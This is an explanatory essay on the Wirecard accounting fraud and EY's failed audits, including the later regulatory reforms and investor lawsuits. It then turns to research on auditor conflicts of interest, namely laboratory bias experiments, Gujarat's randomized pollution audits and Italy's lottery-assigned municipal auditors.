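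Wirecard handled card payments for online shops. In September 2018 its shares passed €190 and it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty largest listed companies. Less than two years later it was insolvent, having disclosed that half of its revenue did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

### Profits from three partners

When a shopper pays by card, a company called an acquirer collects the money, passes it to the shop and keeps a fee. Acquirers need licences from card networks such as Visa, and Wirecard lacked them in some countries. Wirecard said it referred shops in those countries to three partners: Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Each partner was supposed to process the payments, keep a commission and owe Wirecard the rest of the fee. Wirecard called this third-party acquiring.

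This could produce reported profit without any money. Suppose a partner reported that shops had paid it €60 million in fees in one quarter, of which it kept €20 million. Wirecard recorded €60 million of revenue, €20 million of costs and a €40 million debt owed by the partner. On paper, the partner then paid the €40 million into an escrow account, which a trustee held for Wirecard as security against refunds to shoppers. The trustee confirmed the new balance by letter, and Wirecard's bookkeepers reclassified the debt as cash. Somebody could fake a quarter's business with only the partner's statement and the trustee's letter.

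KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) quotes the Financial Times' account of an internal spreadsheet for 2016, in which the three partners brought in €290 million of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, 95 per cent of the group's total, on just over half of its revenue. One partner handled €4.2 billion of card payments and produced €173 million of the profit, more than the rest of Wirecard's €62 billion of payments combined. Wirecard therefore earned about 4.1 cents on each euro that went through this partner and about 0.2 cents on each euro elsewhere. Shops in risky trades such as gambling pay higher fees, so a gap would not prove fraud, but an eighteenfold gap needed explaining.

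The newspaper also tried to find 34 customers named in one partner's records. Eight had shut down before the records showed them doing business in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that each name was a label for a group of hundreds of real shops. KPMG asked for a list matching the labels to the actual customers for 2016 to 2018, but Wirecard never supplied one.

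Prosecutors say the business attributed to Wirecard's partners was invented. The Munich Regional Court declared the company's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated its assets. BTW Media notes that the judges did not have to decide whether anyone had forged particular bank documents.

### Asking the bank or asking the trustee

Cash should be one of the easiest things in a company's accounts to check, because the bank knows the exact balance and normally has no stake in the client's profits. The client authorizes the bank to answer, and the auditor sends the request to an address it has looked up itself. The bank then replies directly to the auditor with the balance, the account owner's name and any claims that others have on the money.

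If the auditor writes to an address supplied by the client, a friend of the client may answer. A false letter is also easier to get from a willing clerk at a bank branch than from a central department.

Wirecard's escrow accounts were in the trustee's name, so the bank did not list Wirecard as its customer. The trustee could tell EY what the accounts held, but the bank needed the trustee's consent to do so. In May 2020, Wirecard argued in *Key aspects of the KPMG report* that the existing documents, including confirmations from the partners and the trustee, were enough for an ordinary annual audit.

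This defence is weak. The trustee worked for Wirecard, which could have asked it to instruct the bank to answer EY. A refusal would have been a warning. The sums were also far too large for an auditor to accept the trustee's word alone.

KPMG also found that Wirecard did not record individual payments into the escrow accounts. Each quarter its bookkeepers waited for the trustee's letter and then entered one lump sum to bring the books up to the balance in it. The books would therefore always match the letter when an auditor compared them. KPMG found no discrepancies either, but it did not consider the match sufficient and asked for bank statements.

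### What EY had in its files

In October 2020 the Bundestag, the German parliament, opened an inquiry into the scandal. The following March it appointed Martin Wambach and three colleagues from the accounting firm Rödl & Partner to review EY's papers. They had about a month. EY let them read the files on its laptops in its Berlin office, on weekdays from eight to six, and they had to leave their phones at reception.

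Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), often called the Wambach report, is based only on the written audit files, because the profession's rule is that undocumented work counts as not done. EY may therefore have done more than the files show. Rödl & Partner also did not judge whether any audit as a whole met the required standard.

EY's papers describe Wirecard's partner business at length, and the firm wrote a memorandum on it in March 2016. The inquiry committee later used this against EY. The committee said, in European Investors' translation, that EY had presented the business accurately and had proposed the accounting that let Wirecard count all of the shops' fees as its own revenue. It concluded that EY could and should have checked whether the business ran as described. Andersen had been in a similar position with the Raptors, whose accounting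 it had helped to design.

Wambach's team found serious shortcomings in the audits for 2014 to 2016. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, EY failed to spot signs of fraud, did not fully follow professional guidelines, and relied on what executives told it about key questions.

During the 2016 audit, EY received a whistleblower's allegations, which its fraud specialists investigated under the name Project Ring. EY raised some 20 issues in that audit, a few of which substantially affected the accounts, but still approved the accounts (BNN Bloomberg, *EY's Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator*, citing the Wambach report). Raising problems and then signing looks more like Andersen's behaviour, but EY may have thought that Wirecard had answered its questions.

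Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021) covers in detail the 2018 audit, the last that EY approved. By then the partners were paying Wirecard itself less and less. PayEasy made a single payment of about €15 million in early 2018, though at the end of the year it owed about €278 million, including advances meant for its shops. EY could not match that payment to any invoice, but it still concluded that its cash testing had raised no objections, and cited the trustee's confirmation as proof.

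That confirmation gave no account numbers, although earlier ones had, and it contained two other inconsistencies. EY's papers do not show that the trustee sent it directly to EY. Company records also listed the trustee as secretary of a company in the Senjo group, one of the partners whose payments he was vouching for. Wambach's team found no sign that EY had looked into the possible conflict of interest.

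There were also oddities in the contracts under which Wirecard bought the payment systems of Al Alam and Senjo, both backdated to the start of 2018. The systems cost €6.5 million each, their technical specifications and diagrams were identical, and the Al Alam contract named the wrong company. In the team's view, EY should have tested the systems once Wirecard owned them, or obtained equivalent proof that they worked, but the files for that year contain no such test. EY did make trial purchases in some of the partners' shops, but it never wrote to the shops to ask what business they did.

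The table sets out what EY had for the escrow money in each year.

| Accounts | What EY relied on | Had the bank's central department answered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | Letters from the trustee in Singapore | No |
| 2018 | A trustee's letter without account numbers | No |
| 2019, by March 2020 | Scanned letters in the name of two Philippine banks | No |
| 2019, by mid-June 2020 | The banks' answer that the letters were false | Yes |

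The evidence is thinner for 2016 and 2017 than for 2018. City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’* summarises a Financial Times report that EY did not check directly with OCBC Bank in Singapore from 2016 to 2018, and instead used documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's investigation, told members of parliament much the same. According to the NZ Herald, he said of the missing bank documents, "For 2016 to 2018, there was just nothing." KPMG competes with EY, so he was not a neutral witness, but the 2018 files support his account.

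### KPMG's investigation

Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees management in a German company, hired KPMG on 31 October 2019 after the Financial Times published its findings about the 34 customers. KPMG worked for six months, during which Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff.

The trustee ended its contract with Wirecard in the same quarter and, according to Wirecard, stopped answering its questions. A law firm in Asia took over on the old trustee's recommendation. KPMG asked Wirecard to show how it had checked the new trustee's reliability but received nothing. The managers' formal resolution to appoint the firm was dated about three months after it had taken over.

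The money had supposedly moved to accounts at two other banks. KPMG received copies of the account statements, which showed each account opening with €1,000 and receiving a much larger sum on 16 December 2019. The statements did not mention Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 a branch employee at one bank told visitors from KPMG that the money there belonged to Wirecard. Later that month both banks apparently sent EY letters confirming this. KPMG wanted confirmation from the banks' central departments but could not get it in time because of the pandemic.

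KPMG traced €85 million of the partners' payments from 2016 to 2018 to real accounts at Wirecard's own bank. A further €1 billion or so had supposedly gone into escrow, but the only evidence for it was the trustee's letters. An outsider could therefore check about 8 per cent of the money. KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue existed.

On 28 April 2020, Wirecard told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of falsified accounts. This was true in a narrow sense, because KPMG had not received the documents that could have settled the matter. KPMG compared more than 200 million transaction records from December 2019 with the partners' statements, and the totals differed by at most 0.017 per cent. But the records came from Wirecard, and KPMG had not yet asked any shops to confirm them.

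Wirecard paid for both firms' work, so client payment alone can't explain why KPMG insisted on bank evidence and EY had not. KPMG had specific accusations to test and no earlier opinions of its own to defend, whereas EY would have had to doubt letters it had accepted for years. KPMG also reported to the supervisory board, at a time when the press would notice a whitewash.

### How much money was missing

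EY's requests eventually reached the head offices of the two Philippine banks, which replied that the documents were false. On 16 and 17 June 2020 EY reported this to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. On 18 June Wirecard admitted that EY could not find enough evidence that €1.9 billion existed and that EY had refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Markus Braun, the chief executive, resigned the next day. On 22 June the company said that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

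Sources give different figures for the missing money. Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion in the trust accounts at the end of 2019, about a quarter of its balance sheet according to the AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), a dissenting report by one party on the inquiry. British newspapers often reported £1.7 billion, the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, about 90 pence to the euro. Reports of €1.7 billion probably use the wrong currency sign. KPMG's figure of €1 billion covers only what the partners had supposedly paid into escrow from 2016 to 2018.

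EY says that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. Some evidence supports this, since somebody produced false bank letters and a branch employee backed them up. But the fraud collapsed soon after the banks' head offices answered. A similar request to the bank in Singapore in early 2017 would probably have exposed it three years sooner, unless the fraudsters had help inside that bank's central department.

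### Who doubted Wirecard and who trusted it

The Financial Times began its series "House of Wirecard" in April 2015 by questioning the company's accounts. In February 2016 short sellers published an anonymous report under the name Zatarra that accused Wirecard of money laundering. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, then profit if the price falls before they buy them back. This gives them a reason to look for fraud, which most shareholders lack, but also a reason to exaggerate what they find.

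BaFin focused on possible market manipulation and investigated the people behind the Zatarra report. On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's Singapore office had falsified accounts, and the shares fell sharply. On 18 February BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers on suspicion of manipulation. Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

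BaFin had some reason for suspicion, because some traders had sold Wirecard shares short just before critical articles appeared. But it could have investigated those traders without banning short sales, and many investors took the ban as a sign that the authorities believed Wirecard. The ban made honest scepticism less profitable and gave the company an official decision to cite against its critics. In terms of the reputation argument, it lowered the chance that anyone would expose a false certificate.

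German law also divided the responsibility for checking Wirecard. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent as a technology company. A private panel, the FREP, had the first duty to examine listed companies' accounts. In February 2019 BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard, but the panel had not finished when the company failed. The *Fast track peer review report* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found deficiencies in both bodies' work and in BaFin's independence from the finance ministry.

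According to a newspaper report cited in a question tabled in the Bundestag, EY warned the audit regulator, APAS, on 13 February 2019 about possible irregularities at Wirecard. EY still gave the 2018 accounts a clean opinion that spring, though it included a separate note about the whistleblowers' allegations.

In August 2019, after the ban and that opinion, Moody's gave Wirecard its first credit rating, Baa3, the lowest investment grade. Wirecard sold €500 million of bonds the following month. Moody's cut the rating to junk on 19 June 2020, the day after EY's refusal became public, and withdrew it a few days later.

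Rating agencies do not audit borrowers. They start from the audited accounts, so Moody's rating of Wirecard depended on EY's opinion, which depended on the trustee. A cautious fund manager who looked for a clean audit and an investment-grade rating would have found both and counted them as two opinions. But on the most important question, whether the cash existed, the rating depended on the audit, so both were wrong together, much as the slices inside a CDO defaulted together.

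Politicians disagreed over who was to blame. The opposition members' draft report, described in DW's *Wirecard* (2021), held the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, politically responsible for BaFin's failure. His fellow Social Democrats preferred to talk about the auditors. One of them, Cansel Kiziltepe, who according to the Daily Herald was trying to defend Scholz, said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud". Both criticisms can be right. BaFin's president lost his job in early 2021.

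### What EY lost

In April 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. APAS (2023) also banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. EY could keep and renew the audits it already had. The sanctions, which could be appealed, concerned Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

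EY responded that it regretted not uncovering what it called a "collusive fraud" (The Millennial Source's *Germany’s APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (2023)). APAS did not formally decide whether the firm had acted negligently or on purpose, which left open the most important question for investors' lawsuits.

Commerzbank, the state development bank KfW and the fund manager DWS had decided against using EY as their auditor before the regulator acted. Most of Andersen's clients had stayed until prosecutors charged the firm. But all three German institutions had lost money on Wirecard, so they knew more about EY's work and had more reason to be angry about it than an ordinary client. EY went on auditing many other large companies.

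The authorities classified the Wambach report because it drew on more than 150 internal EY documents. Members of parliament went to the Federal Court of Justice to have the full text released and lost, as City AM's *German MPs fail in bid to publish ‘dynamite’ report* describes. The newspaper Handelsblatt published it in November 2021.

### The 2021 law

Germany changed its rules within a year of the collapse. The Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity, in force since July 2021, limits how long an auditor can serve a client and makes bad audits more expensive for the auditor. The table shows the main changes for companies listed on a regulated stock market.

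| Rule | Before | Since the 2021 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest time with one audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 after a tender and 24 with joint auditors | 10 years |
| Longest time with one lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |
| Damages for ordinary negligence | Up to €4m per audit | Up to €16m per audit |
| Damages for gross negligence | Up to €4m per audit | No limit |
| Tax and valuation advice by the auditor | Partly allowed | Banned |
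| First check on published accounts | The private panel | BaFin, from 2022 |

Banks already had to change auditors after ten years, so Wirecard's own bank replaced EY with PwC for the 2019 accounts, as a PwC partner told the inquiry (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/31*, 2021). EY still audited the parent company, whose accounts included the escrow money, and PwC had no part in that audit. A strict ten-year limit for the parent would have brought in a new auditor only at about the time EY refused to sign, too late to help anyone who relied on the accounts for 2014 to 2018.

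The shorter limit may still do some good. An auditor who knows that a rival will review the files in a few years has more reason to ask for the bank's letter now. But a new audit firm takes time to learn a complicated business, and a company with something to hide may prefer an auditor who doesn't know where to look.

The new liability rules address the weakness of the old ones more directly. Under the former cap, a grossly negligent auditor owed the company at most €4 million per audit, about 0.2 per cent of the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard. Liability for gross negligence is now unlimited, and gross negligence would probably include accepting such a sum on a trustee's word. But the auditor owes these damages to the company it audited, and the act gave no similar claim to shareholders who relied on the audit opinion when they bought shares.

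### Investors against EY

Wirecard's shareholders have sought up to €8.5 billion in damages. Braun and what remains of the company are generally thought to have little money left, so investors are looking to EY, which is solvent, for compensation. When the Bavarian Supreme Court gave its first ruling in February 2025, nearly 8,700 investors had sued, and another 19,000 had registered claims without suing, according to tagesschau's *Dämpfer für Zehntausende Wirecard-Kläger*.

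German law lets courts settle the questions common to many investors' suits in one model case. In the Wirecard model case, Bavarian judges ruled that the procedure covers only claims over false information given to the capital market. Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts with EY's opinions attached, so claims against EY could not be included.

The lead plaintiff and 1,076 other investors appealed. The Federal Court of Justice rejected all the appeals in a decision reported in October 2026 (case III ZB 7/25). Investors may still sue EY individually, but they must show that the firm breached its duties as an auditor (dpa-AFX, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026).

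This standard is hard on people who relied on the audit opinion. Companies pay for audit opinions mainly because outsiders read them, yet for the purposes of the model case the auditor had not informed those outsiders of anything. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the federal judges also pointed out that EY would be liable to investors only if it had intentionally harmed them in a way contrary to public policy, so ordinary carelessness would not be enough. German courts have accepted in principle that an auditor can be liable on this basis if it recklessly vouches for something it never checked, so the dispute over the bank confirmations matters a great deal to both sides.

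The investors' lawyers call the evidence against EY overwhelming, though they have an interest in sounding confident. They welcome the ruling because the Munich courts can now resume the individual suits that were on hold during the model case, and they hope to finish in 2027. Investors who only registered a claim have three months to file a suit. EY said in 2025 that it still considered the suits unfounded.

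The criminal trial of Braun and two other former managers has been running in Munich since December 2022. Everyone there agrees that there was a fraud worth billions, but they dispute who committed it. Braun denies any wrongdoing and says he did not know what others at the company were doing. When last reported, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

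## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they check

Studies of real audits, such as those of consulting fees, are hard to interpret because companies choose their auditors, and a company that wants a lenient one may also differ in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who works for whom. Psychologists have done so with auditors and volunteers in the laboratory, and economists with several hundred factories in western India.

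### The same accounts for two employers

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the main problem with auditing was unconscious bias, not fraud. Bookkeeping often requires judgement, and even an honest auditor who is close to a client may favour it without noticing. According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, Bazerman's evidence came from 139 auditors who each judged five cases. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) gives a full account of what appears to be the same experiment.

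Each auditor worked for one of the four big firms in the United States, and they had five years' experience on average. They read cases in which a company had made an aggressive accounting choice where the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them to look at the same accounts. All of them had to say whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were.

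One case shows how much room for judgement the auditors had. A chain of sports shops sells memberships that last one year, three years or a lifetime, takes in $1.28 million, and counts all of it as this year's income. An accountant who spread the fees over the life of each membership would count about $182,000 if she expected lifetime members to stay for ten years, and about $224,000 if she expected five. She would probably object to the $1.28 million, but nobody could prove that either lower figure was right.

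Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. Each auditor judged five cases, so the gap amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. Nine people withdrew their answers, and with only 130 left, the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. The company's auditors also proposed slightly more favourable figures of their own, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

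The participants had unusual reasons to be strict. Their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its conviction. Several worried that their old firm's fate would reflect badly on them. This may be why they rejected about three quarters of the accounts. Even so, a sentence or two about who had hired them was enough to bias their judgments toward that party.

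Because the cases had no agreed answers, we can't tell whether the company's auditors were too kind or the investor's too harsh. Moore and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, having some auditors work out their own figure before they saw the company's, but it made no measurable difference.

### Paying people to be accurate

If the auditors were only trying to please their imaginary employer, a reward for accuracy should have removed their bias. To test this, Moore and colleagues simulated the sale of a company with 112 volunteers, who did not have to be auditors. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side, and all four read the same file on the company. The buyer and seller each gave an estimate of the company's value, their advisers endorsed it or suggested changes, and the two sides then bargained over the price.

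The advisers also wrote down a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, and were told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. Advisers whose private estimates came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3, so favouring the client at this stage could only reduce their pay.

The advisers' estimates still favoured their clients. A second experiment, with 112 volunteers, varied how well advisers knew their clients and gave a similar result. In this experiment, the buyers and sellers also made private estimates.

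| Who made the private estimate | Buyer's side | Seller's side | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers, when the type of pay varied | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m |
| Advisers, when contact with the client varied | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m |
| The buyers and sellers themselves | $11.0m | $18.4m | $7.4m |

In the top row, the average estimate on each side falls outside the range of $11 million to $17 million that earned the bonus.

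Moore and colleagues had expected the type of pay to matter more than it did. Some advisers got a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small fee plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards, to imitate an auditor's hope of keeping the account. The type of pay made no reliable difference to the advisers' private estimates, and even those on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of side and pay, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a very large effect and is poor evidence that fees don't matter.

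The advisers who hoped for more work endorsed only 17 per cent of their clients' valuations, while the others endorsed about half. But two thirds of the changes the first group suggested urged the client to be bolder, by asking a higher price as a seller or offering a lower one as a buyer.

Contact with the client may have increased the bias. Advisers who sat beside their clients were biased towards them by $3.5 million on average, compared with $1.4 million for those who never met them, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

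### Why honesty and disclosure may not be enough

The reputation argument assumes that a certifier knows when her certificate is false. If she has sincerely come to believe it, heavier penalties won't change her mind. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

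The 2010 paper suggests how this might work. When someone who has been arguing that a company is valuable is asked for a neutral view, her reasons for thinking so come to mind first. A real auditor also faces uneven pressures. She knows the managers a bad report will upset and sees them every day, while the investors who rely on her are strangers and any lawsuit is years away and may never come.

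The advisers knew they were biased, rating the effect of their role on their private estimates at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they badly underestimated the effect in dollars. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million. Correcting each estimate by the amount its author admitted would have shrunk the gap between the two sides only from $7.8 million to $6.8 million.

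Under disclosure rules, investors learn that the client pays the auditor, and perhaps how much, but not how far this distorts the accounts. Investors who correct too little are still misled, while those who correct too much penalise companies whose auditors were strict. Cain, who wrote a dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure, examined the psychology behind them. One worry is that an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel that she has done her duty and can bias her advice a little more.

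In their SEC testimony, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the regulator to remove the conflicts of interest: "Forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions." Bazerman also doubted that having audit firms check each other's work would cure unconscious bias, though he thought it might reduce outright fraud, according to a news report headed *Harvard Professor* (2002). None of the experiments included a reviewer, so they don't show whether he was right. A reviewer who has never worked for the client should be less biased toward it than the auditor is, unless she wants to stay on good terms with the audit firm under review.

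### How far the laboratory resembles an audit

The bias could be smaller in a real audit than in these tasks, where a wrong answer cost a volunteer $3 and cost the professional auditors nothing. Nobody risked a lawsuit, a lost licence or a prison sentence, and no second partner reviewed the work. Moore and colleagues name the missing threat of punishment as perhaps the most serious limit of their studies. They reply that real auditors face pressures in both directions, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these cancelled out exactly.

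The volunteers also had to advise a buyer or seller on getting a good price before switching to a neutral role, whereas auditors are supposed to be neutral throughout. Andersen came closer to the volunteers' position when it advised on the design of the Raptors and then audited them. The wish to seem consistent might also explain part of the result, since the volunteers gave each private estimate after a public one.

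Years of daily contact and large fees should make an auditor more loyal to a client than a line in a questionnaire would. The experiments are good evidence that sincere people lean towards whoever hired them. They can't show how much of this bias remains in a finished audit, and the mixed evidence on consulting fees suggests that on average it may not be much.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Measuring how often auditors in the field are wrong requires an independent check of what they audited, which is expensive for a company's accounts but fairly easy for smoke and wastewater. The Indian state of Gujarat has used private pollution auditors since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants that might pollute heavily had to hire and pay an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured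 pollutants, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

On paper the rules were strict. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years running, while Germany now allows the auditors of listed companies ten. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

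Plants could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Taking the measurements properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the scheme, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested another arrangement. It covered all 473 plants in the scheme around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

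| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the readings | Very few | A second measurement of a random 20 per cent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges took the second measurements unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. Their colleges did not audit plants of this kind, so they had no clients to protect. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

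The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The experiment therefore tested how auditors behave when they don't depend on the plant for their fee, but not whether plants would accept a levy to pay for auditors they hadn't chosen.

### What the second measurements showed

Late in the second year the researchers also re-measured emissions at some plants under the old rules, without having warned the auditors that they might. The starkest result was for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the researchers found that 59 per cent did. The comparison covers only about 74 plants, which the researchers picked partly to include auditors who worked under both sets of rules, so the exact figures may not hold for all 240.

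Auditors under the old rules also reported suspiciously similar numbers. They gave 73 per cent of plants a reading between 75 and 100 per cent of the particulate limit, but only 19 per cent of the second measurements fell in that range. A reading just under the limit keeps the plant legal and is more believable than a very low one.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, while the second visit was a surprise. That could explain part of the gap without dishonest auditing. But the auditors also reported too few very clean plants, which good behaviour on the day can't explain. Auditors inventing safe-looking numbers would produce both patterns.

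Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, where only 14 per cent belonged.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each of these firms with itself, to test whether the new rules had changed how firms behaved or only attracted more honest ones. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the new rules applied. These auditors could measure pollution accurately when they had an incentive to.

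About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raised the estimate, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

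The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. They were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the plant's power in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for readings above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to be punished even if its audit was accurate.

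Plants could also avoid the auditors, and about three in ten filed no report in a typical year under either set of rules. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the worst polluters were especially likely to do so. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative and the estimate of clean-up costs incomplete.

### Which of the four changes worked

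Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for a reliable answer.

There is some weaker evidence on the effects of particular parts of the new rules. Auditors under these rules reported more pollution than the others from the start, before anyone had offered them a bonus for accuracy. Their reported levels then drifted down, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner, and jumped again at the start of the second year, just as the bonuses began. Something else might have changed then, but the timing suggests that the bonuses helped. The checks also seem to have mattered by themselves, since auditors under the old rules became more accurate after somebody had recently re-measured one of their plants.

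The economists' reasoning suggests that the parts depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If someone checked their readings but the plant still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still win them work. An auditor assigned at random for a fee below the cost of measuring would have good reason not to measure. The Gujarat experiment did not test random assignment on its own.

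The laboratory results are another reason for caution about the lottery. Moore and colleagues also assigned their advisers to a side and paid some of them a flat fee, but those advisers still leaned toward their side. Their bias was probably different from the bias in Gujarat, though. Auditors there mostly reported numbers that they must have known were false or had never measured, and better incentives can stop that. It is much less clear that better incentives would correct an auditor who believes what she signs.

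### Pollutants, accounts and ratings

The second measurement was possible because a chimney emits a definite amount of dust, which another team can measure a few days later with the same kind of equipment. Some of what financial auditors check, such as a bank balance, can be verified in the same way. A second auditor could have written directly to Wirecard's supposed bank in Singapore, just as Gujarat's engineering colleges measured the dust again. But the value of a sports club's goodwill is a matter of judgement, and the most anyone can do is ask another accountant. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion would reward them for sharing the profession's usual view, which may itself favour clients.

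Ratings are even harder to check, because their accuracy shows only after years and only across many ratings. Suppose an agency gives AAA to 100 bonds that each have a 2 per cent risk of default over ten years, about ten times the rate in Fitch's records for AAA companies. If the bonds default independently, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them will default, and the checker has to wait ten years to find out. Accuracy bonuses for the assigned raters that the Senate wanted in 2010 would therefore come late and depend partly on luck.

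Assigning auditors by lottery also costs more where they need time to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in financial auditing should perhaps last longer than a year. They add that reputation may matter more in large, concentrated audit markets than it did in Gujarat, although they note that recent American history is not encouraging. In a companion paper, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat.

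### Auditors chosen by lot since then

Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it has some interest in the reform's success. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee. These are two of the experiment's four parts, and the experiment could not show whether they work as well without the other two.

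In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules allow only registered auditors to do the work and assign them at random to keep them impartial (Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025)). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique in Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what could undermine the auditors' credibility.

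Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Italy was already creating something close to an exception. Its towns must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors used to choose those auditors. In August 2011, under pressure from the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayor's choice with a lottery. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used these different dates to compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not.

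After the lottery was introduced, far fewer auditors had ties to the towns they audited. Before it, 31 per cent lived in the town they audited and mayors reappointed 57 per cent for a second term. Afterwards both figures were about 1 per cent. The share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent.

Towns with a randomly chosen auditor spent 9 per cent more on repaying debt and improved their net budget surplus by 8 per cent, mainly by collecting over 20 per cent more property tax without raising rates. The gains were larger where many buildings had been missing from the tax register, which suggests that mayors had been tolerating evasion by people who voted for them. Other austerity measures took effect everywhere at once, so they can't easily explain why each town's results changed when it switched to a randomly chosen auditor.

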